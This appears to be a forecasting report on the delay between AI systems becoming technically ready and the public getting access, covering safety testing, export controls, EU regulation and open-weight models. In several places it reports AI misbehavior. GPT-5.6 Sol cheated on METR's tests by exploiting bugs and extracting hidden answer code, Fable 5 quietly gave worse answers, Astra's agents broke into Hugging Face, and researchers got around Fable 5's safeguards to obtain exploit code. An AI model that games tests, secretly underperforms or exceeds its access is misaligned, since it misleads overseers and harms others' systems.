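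Progress looks slower by a simple count of completed tasks. Those odds imply that AI should complete about five of the ten by the end of the year. By mid-August it had completed three, with a fourth in dispute, which is at most slightly ahead of schedule.

Many forecasters have also corrected themselves already. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, months after the institute had published their earlier errors, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he adjusted at the end of 2025. Adjusting LEAP's dates for the errors of 2025 may therefore correct for them twice.

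The LEAP experts' conditional median for AGI was 2050, which was 24 years away when they gave it. Dividing that wait by how many times faster AI has progressed than expected gives a corrected wait. Planned Obsolescence's estimate suggests a factor of about 1.4. FrontierMath suggests at least 5, because in 2025 the experts expected AI to take more than five years to reach a score that it passed in about one.

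| AI faster than expected by a factor of | Correcting the whole wait | Correcting half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2043 | 2047 |
| 5 | 2031 | 2040 |

The last column assumes that half of the wait is for things that benchmarks barely measure, such as reliability over months, a product at an acceptable price, and the panel's agreement that AGI exists. The top row is more sensible than the factor of 5, which comes from the most extreme forecasting error available, in the subject where AI has improved most. The top row's adjustment is worth making and moves LEAP's date three to seven years earlier, but that is still well after 2027.

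The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario was too aggressive, but its forecasts during 2026 were too cautious, so it has no steady bias to correct. Applying the same correction anyway, by assuming 75% of the predicted pace, would move a forecast of the end of 2027 to spring 2028.

The results most relevant to the average-human standard are for everyday tasks that many ordinary adults do. Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and a 20% chance that it would be able to organize a wedding for 100. In August it was unclear whether AI could manage the party, and it was clearly far from managing the wedding. AI has progressed roughly as forecast on this kind of everyday work, whereas forecasters were off by decades on mathematics that almost nobody can do.

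## Time spent on testing and safeguards before release

Forecasts of technical readiness leave out the wait before the public can use the system. That wait starts with testing and safeguards, which took about seven months for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 and between a few weeks and three and a half months for the best-documented models of 2025 and 2026. The waits have become shorter, but the public now often gets a limited version of a model, and some strong models are never released outside the company.

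### From training to a release decision

A developer first trains a model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant and improves its reasoning. The developer saves snapshots during training, and staff may start using an early one before training ends, so it is hard to say when a model is technically ready. The seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release include post-training, when OpenAI was still building the system rather than delaying the release of a finished one.

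Developers then test the model for dangerous abilities. For Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic had five teams work through a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using AI. In a similar trial on chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the results. Some tests used a version of the model without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

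Outside evaluators often run their own tests at the same time, and engineers build safeguards against any dangers found. At Anthropic, specialists then write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how the model changes the company's risk assessment.

Evaluators can't veto a release. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Transformer complained in April that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A company in a hurry can therefore shorten outside testing or skip some of it.

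### How long released models took

The two longest waits below come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Buck and Anders count from "Q*", an internal result that existed by November 2023.

Some of the newer dates come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles public information about outside testing. Others come from company documents, such as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

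| Model | Start of the count | Public release | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Internal result, by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-5 | METR gets a snapshot, July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | At least 4 weeks | Michael Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research gets a snapshot, January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | At least 12 days | Michael Chen |
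| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Staff start using Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | 15 weeks | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests raise the alarm, August 6, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | At least 4 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Latest training data, June 2026 | By September 10, 2026 | At most about 14 weeks | Anthropic |

These waits are not directly comparable, because each starts from whatever event the public knows about. A snapshot exists before an evaluator receives it, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 figures are minimums. The Fable 5.1 figure is a maximum, because a model can't have finished training before its latest data existed. The ten-month figure for o1 overstates how long OpenAI held back a finished system, because OpenAI still had to turn an early research result into a product. The delay for recent models seems to be about one to four months,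 and there is no good evidence of a delay close to GPT-4's seven months.

A safety problem can also slow training itself, as it did with Astra. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and strengthened the safeguards. In tests using requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

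OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. Pauses like these delay development as well as release. A forecaster who assumes that nobody slows development and then adds a few months for safety testing would not account for them.

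### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators usually have much less time than the whole delay. These are the main cases since late 2024 in Michael Chen's compilation.

| Model | Released | Time outside evaluators had |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | METR: 6 and 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
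| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR: 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research: under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; its US counterpart: a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; its US counterpart: a week |
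| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days |

The list is far from complete because Michael Chen included only models with a published or roughly known access time, and many developers don't give one. It covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind appears once, for a 2024 model that testers had for "a number of weeks". Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which Chen spot-checked and corrected. Access time can also be longer than testing time, since evaluators may not start testing as soon as they get a model.

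The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that may have met this, because METR got its first snapshot exactly four weeks before release. A company that now gives evaluators one week would have to add three more to follow the code. The delay to release would be shorter if evaluators could work while engineers built safeguards, and even three weeks is small compared with the decades between forecasts.

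More time doesn't always produce a better test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may change a lot during those 20 days, so evaluators could test a different version from the one customers get. For example, the UK institute found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and the later one, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

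A week is too short to answer some questions, though. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. It exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable and based its conclusions partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

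Better tests would take time to build, which could delay release further. So far, developers seem to have relied more on judgment. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its assessments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective judgments.

### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behavior for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Further tests showed that the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

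On April 7, Anthropic gave a small group of vetted organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. It reasoned that defenders should have the model first because its ability to find flaws would also help attackers. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction, so the company could have released the model more widely, as could a rival with a similar model.

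Access then widened quickly. In late May, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned a general release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2, it announced it would expand Glasswing to around 200 organizations (9to5Mac, 2026). A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted group.

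Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the full safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model's abilities into a rival model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

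Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK institute made some progress toward one in a brief test.

The restricted release came six weeks after staff first used the model, and the public release came nine weeks after that. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

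The nine weeks are the best available estimate of how much a serious danger adds to the delay, but part of that time may have gone into developing Fable 5 rather than into safeguards. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Fable 5 was a newer model of similar or slightly greater ability, at less than half the price.

Anthropic also accepted crude safeguards so that it could launch sooner. It designed the classifiers to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, even if they caught harmless ones too. As a result, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

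Requests about building advanced AI caused the most trouble. At first, Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to them without telling the user, and researchers protested. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic soon changed the model to refuse openly or hand the request to Opus. A longer delay before release might have produced a better public version.

### When a limited version counts as available

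Anyone could buy access to Fable 5 without vetting, but they could not use all of its abilities, so whether it made Mythos-level AI publicly available depends on whether partial access counts. The same arrangement was still in place in November 2026 for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents. The difference comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened.

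A release like this should count under the average-human standard. A typical adult can't find flaws in an operating system or design a virus, so blocking that work removes nothing the standard requires. The classifiers also catch ordinary biology questions, but the weaker model that answers them instead is still far better at biology than most people.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has to beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks. If its developer blocked advanced biology and security work in the public version, that version would fall short of TED-AI, even though vetted customers could use the full system.

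The problem is worst for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Fable 5's classifiers already limit help with designing training systems for the most advanced models, which is close to the work that defines an SAR. A company could sell a version of an SAR to everyone while blocking most of the research abilities that define it. Forecasting when the public will get an SAR therefore depends mostly on predicting company policy.

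OpenAI similarly released Astra to the public in September but at first let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

### Whether the delays will grow

Buck and Anders think competition is the main reason companies now release models soon after finishing them. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 private for seven months because it had a big lead, but it probably couldn't do that now. Buck and Anders guess that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing what outsiders will know two and a half months later. That guess covers safety methods and company plans as well as new models, but it is roughly comparable to the delays in the table.

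Competition also limits how long one company can keep an ability from the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a capable reasoning model in January 2025 for anyone to download. The release made it less useful for a US company to withhold a similar model.

Suppose one company reaches human-level AI in January and plans to keep it internal for a year. A second company reaches it in June and releases its system in September. The public then waits eight months after the first system was built, instead of a year.

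Buck and Anders expect that if one company pulls far ahead of the others because its AI speeds up its research, it will feel less pressure to release anything. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a study based on 25 interviews, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The study's other count was more one-sided, with 17 of the 25 participants expecting more internal use.

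The most common reason participants gave for keeping a model secret, in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants cited a shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing could do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by using its computers to serve customers. The main argument for release, also made in ten interviews, was that companies need revenue and investors. Those needs have grown with the cost of training, so a company would probably have to sell something, but it could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself.

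In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), Delaney and Acharya argued that the incentive to keep models internal would grow as AI got better at research, and that some important systems might never reach the public. Their example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but would not be released for months.

Anthropic's "Model 2" fits the prediction. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using the model heavily and that the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

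Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. Mowshowitz suggests other plausible reasons for not releasing Model 2, including that it is too specialized for the public or would help others build AI faster. One unreleased model with several possible explanations doesn't establish a trend. Keeping a model internal also doesn't necessarily delay public access to its abilities, because a later model can provide them, as Fable 5 did after Mythos Preview.

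The danger posed by human-level AI is the stronger reason to expect longer delays before its release. By the time a system catches up with the average adult in its last weak areas, such as memory, it will probably already be far better than most people at hacking and biology, so it would need safeguards at least as good as Fable 5's. Preparing these safeguards needn't take longer with each model, because developers can reuse much of what they built for earlier ones, but a new kind of danger could require new defenses.

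One to four months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for testing and safeguards on a system that just meets the average-human standard, though there is a real chance they would take longer. The delay could be much longer for an SAR, because its developer would gain more from keeping it secret.

### A constant delay can hide a growing gap

Even if the delay stays the same length, the difference between what a company has and what the public can use will grow if progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *D* months and the release delay is *L* months, the company's best model can handle tasks longer than the public's by a factor of

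2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | Delay of 3.5 months | Delay of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 3.6 months (the pace in November 2026) | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.8 months (if the pace doubled again) | 3.8 times | 14.8 times |

At the current pace of progress, a 3.5-month delay leaves the public about as far behind as a seven-month delay did at the older pace. Fable 5's wait was half as long as GPT-4's, but by this measure the public may have been just as far behind in 2026 as in 2023. If progress doubled in speed again, companies would have to cut the delay to less than two months to keep the gap from growing.

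A wider gap doesn't change when the public gets human-level AI, which still comes *L* months after technical readiness. But by then the developer may be using a much better system. Delaney and Acharya suggest treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms use unreleased models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Faster progress would give those firms more flaws to fix in the same time.

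## Legal and distribution delays, and the total delay to public access

Testing and safeguards have recently taken one to four months, but a finished model may also have to wait for regulators or computing capacity. In the best-documented cases, this extra wait was about two to ten weeks. A ban lasting years is much less likely, but even a 10% chance of one can move the median date for public access by more than all the ordinary delays combined.

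### Late and missing releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, is the most complete record of legal delays. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the European Union and the UK later than its US release or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause.

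The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Together these roughly match the study's 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places apparently counts twice.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The share attributed to regulation may be slightly too high, because public sources include companies' own explanations, and companies would rather blame a regulator than admit that their product wasn't ready.

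The 11% combines late releases with models that never arrived, so it doesn't measure how long Europeans usually waited. The best comparison for the first human-level system is with models that led the field when they came out. The UK never waited for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could use the model through the developer interface as soon as Americans could.

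Meta raises the average because it has delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) gives Meta's Llama 4 as an example. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies have become better at compliance, or that regulators have clarified how the law applies to language models.

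Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Images, audio and live video faced more difficulty than text, which could matter for a system that has to see and hear as well as a person does. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and were slower to clarify it.

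*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that technology companies also blame the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act for delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that either law had delayed a language model, but its data end in May 2026, before the EU could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament is considering changes that would ease data rules for AI developers, while a review of copyright law could make releases harder.

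### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has intervened less often than European regulators but much more abruptly. In June 2026 it cut off a model that was already on sale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organizations |
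| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. American citizens could legally have kept access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

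Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. A script that Willison (2026) ran to message Fable 5 every minute stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later.

The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost 19 days. Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages. About 200 firms had used Mythos models before the order (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Around 100 US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

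The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

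Undersecretary Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, defended the order. He told reporters that the government had independently evaluated the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. Anthropic published far more detail than the government did, but it had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license to export something. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. It also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Just Security reports that the government had often used these letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But this was the first known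 use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions cited in the letter. One is a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This is a strange basis for an order covering all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

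It is doubtful whether either provision covers people who only use a model. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the person receives the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's parameters or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, a close parallel, as a service outside the rules.

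Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about this. But the export rules exempt compiled software from the ban on release to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The possibility of copying alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough.

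The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually take much longer than a week to rule, so a legally doubtful order can still keep a model from the public for weeks.

### Voluntary review in the United States

Ten days before the export controls, Trump had ruled out any mandatory licensing of AI models under his new executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Just Security argues that the administration could not have used this order to impose mandatory licensing without authority from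 an existing law or a new one from Congress.

The arrangement soon affected OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners that day. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request therefore delayed the public release by at least 12 days.

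Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials were approving access customer by customer, but OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' names with the government. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing who gets early access to new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

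The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls this effectively a licensing system, because any company that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument in June. They are probably right that the requests are hard to refuse, but the delays have been short, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September.

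Future delays are hard to predict because the government has kept its detailed framework for testing AI models secret. It finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

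### Laws that can stop a release and laws that require reports

Of the rules now in force, data protection law and US export controls have the clearest power to delay a model.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | In force | Can delay a release or keep a model out of the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Requires documentation, with no approval before release |
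| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Could delay particular products, such as hiring software |
| US export controls | In force | Can stop access immediately |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | Up to 30 days of early government access, formally voluntary |

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but missing summaries haven't stopped releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the EU five days after this requirement took effect, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that neither company had published a meaningful summary. When enforcement began on August 2, 2026, researchers found 39 summaries and judged that 20 were still missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed,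 20 still missing*.

Companies may take these duties more seriously now that the EU can enforce them. Article 93 of the Act also allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. That power could interrupt access to a model after its release, much as the American export controls did.

The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses cover areas such as employment, education, credit scoring and medical devices. The EU has postponed them, as DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Create Breathing Room for AI Governance* explains. The rules could delay the European release of an AI system that screens job applicants, but people could still use the underlying model for other work.

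### Lawsuits and proposed slowdowns

A lawsuit against an AI company delays a release only if a court orders the company to wait or the company waits to avoid such an order. Lawsuits can also speed up access. Legion Legaltech challenged the export controls in the hope of doing so.

The US Constitution could make a long legal ban difficult. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint, a government limit on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. But Mark and Scher also think free speech protections probably don't cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so a carefully drafted ban could survive.

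Congress could also create clearer powers to restrict models. Members introduced two bills in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict models temporarily, subject to court review. Such a power would probably delay releases by weeks or months rather than years.

A slowdown could last much longer, and its effect depends on what it restricts. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues support would mainly slow development and so postpone technical readiness. A ban on releasing finished systems would lengthen the release delay without changing when the technology is ready. Counting the same pause in both the development time and the release delay would make the forecast date of public access too late.

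### Computing capacity, price and location

A company can put a model on sale and still not have enough computing power to serve everyone. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week, after which they had to pay extra. The model was publicly available throughout, but people who couldn't afford the extra charges had much less access to it.

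Current prices are low enough for most businesses. Anthropic charges the vetted users of Mythos 5.2 $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 for every million that it writes. An agent that read ten million tokens and wrote one million in a day would cost

10 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $120

This is less than most American office workers earn in a day. But some jobs need many agents working at once, and the first human-level system could cost much more to run than today's models. A price of $1,000 a day would still meet LEAP's cost limit for AGI (five times the cost of human labor) in well-paid professions, but few individuals could pay it.

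Availability also depends on where people live. A system could reach Americans on the day of its release and Europeans ten weeks later, while US controls kept it from everyone else. A forecast of "public availability" therefore needs to specify a country. GovAI thinks US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. This avoids most of the restrictions above, because neither the developer nor a government can switch off copies already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored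 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

The lag varies by type of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months in October 2025, but 6–7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Seven months may be the better guide for the average-human standard, because visual processing was one of the areas where AI fell furthest short of the well-educated adult in 2025.

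If the first human-level system reaches the public one to four months after it is technically ready, an open-weight equivalent might follow four to seven months after that, or five to eleven months after technical readiness. Most people couldn't run it at home at first. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Until an equivalent model could run on such a card, people could rent access from companies that host open-weight models.

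Open-weight competition therefore limits how long government bans, as well as company secrecy, can delay public access. If the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold a human-level system for five years, Chinese developers would probably publish a comparable one long before the five years were up. This limit is less reliable if every leading company withholds its best models, because open-weight developers could no longer distill them and might fall further behind. China could also restrict open releases. A delay of more than five years would therefore probably require several governments to act, though not necessarily together.

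### Physical systems

Robots usually take longer to approve than software because they need permission in each place where they operate. Waymo, for example, opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, but not until June 2024 in San Francisco, where it needed permits from two state agencies. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so permits don't explain all of the three years and eight months between the two launches.

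A forecast that includes physical work could need to allow for a similar delay between the first working robot and one that people can use where they live. Most of this delay wouldn't apply to the average-human standard, which covers only mental work.

### From a technical date to a public one

Forecasters can't add up the lengths of the stages of a release, because the stages overlap. Adding medians can mislead even when one stage follows another. Suppose testing and legal clearance each have a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking a year, independently of each other. The two medians add up to two months, but the median total is 13 months, because there is a 64% chance that at least one stage takes a year.

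| Total wait | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Both stages are short | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| 13 months | One is short and one is long | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| 24 months | Both are long | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

The median total is 13 months, because the chance of finishing in two is only 36%.

The correct method is to work out how early the system would have to be technically ready for each possible delay, and then weight the results by the chance of that delay. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the chance of technical readiness is 45% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of August 2030 and 52% by the end of 2030. Suppose also that, regardless of when the system is ready, the release delay is four months with 70% probability, one year with 20% and more than five years with 10%.

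For the public to have the system by the end of 2030, a four-month delay requires technical readiness by the end of August 2030, and a one-year delay requires it by the end of 2029. A delay of more than five years would require it before the end of 2025, when no such system existed. The chance of public availability by the end of 2030 is therefore

0.7 × 50% + 0.2 × 45% + 0.1 × 0% = 44%

This is 8 percentage points below the 52% chance of technical readiness by the same date. The long delay accounts for 5.2 of those points and the two shorter delays for 1.4 each.

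Delays push back the median date of public availability by more than the median delay. In this example, the median date for technical readiness is August 2030, and four months is both the median and the most likely delay, but the chance of public availability by December 2030 is only 44%. If the chance of technical readiness keeps rising by about 7 percentage points a year, as it does here, the chance of public availability reaches 50% around the end of 2031, about 16 months after the technical median.

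The result depends heavily on the chance of a very long delay. The next table shows the result for different values of that chance, with the ratio between the chances of a four-month and a one-year delay held fixed. It assumes that no very long delay ends before the dates in the last column.

| Chance of a delay over five years | Public availability by end-2030 | Public median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | Early 2031 |
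| 5% | 46% | Mid-2031 |
| 10% | 44% | End of 2031 |
| 20% | 39% | End of 2032 |

Recent delays have all been much shorter than five years, and the open-weight lag is a good reason to choose one of the upper rows. But governments have never had to decide about a system that matches people across all mental work, so recent delays may not predict this one well.

If the long delay were two years instead of more than five, a system that was ready by the end of 2028 would reach the public by the end of 2030. With a 38% chance of technical readiness by the end of 2028, this adds 0.1 × 38%, or about 4 points, and brings the chance of public availability by the end of 2030 to about 48%. Extending the delay from five years to fifty would not change the 2030 forecast, but it would matter a great deal for a 2040 forecast.

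The calculation also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the system is ready. It might, since an early and sudden arrival could alarm governments more than a gradual one. If systems ready by the end of 2029 face a 20% chance of the long delay and later ones still face 10%, the earlier systems contribute 0.8 × 45% = 36%. Systems ready between January and August 2030 contribute 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%, because they reach the public in time only if the delay is four months. The total falls from 44% to 39.5%.
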